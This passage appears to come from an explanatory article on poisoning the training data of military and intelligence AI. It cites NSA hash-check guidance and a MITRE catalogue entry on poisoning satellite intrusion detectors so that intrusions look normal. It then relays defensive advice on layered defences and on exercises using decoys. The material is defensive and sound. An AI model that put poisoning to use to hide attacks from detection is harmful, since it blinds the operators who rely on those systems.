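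Official guidance deals mostly with files and software. For example, the hash checks that the National Security Agency and its partners recommend help protect a military model that starts from web photographs. MITRE's *Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry on space systems in a public catalogue of attacks and defences, concerns software that detects intruders on a satellite by learning what normal telemetry, radio signals and commands look like. An attacker who poisons the training data could make an intrusion look normal. The entry doesn't cover pictures of the ground, and the technique has not yet been linked to the artefacts that the catalogue uses to connect attacks with defences.

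Hershkovitz gives broader advice, recommending that the people in charge of military and intelligence systems use several layers of defence, assume that some poisoning will occur, and run exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI output. For decoys, an exercise could include pictures of objects the organisers had built themselves, so they would know which labels were wrong.
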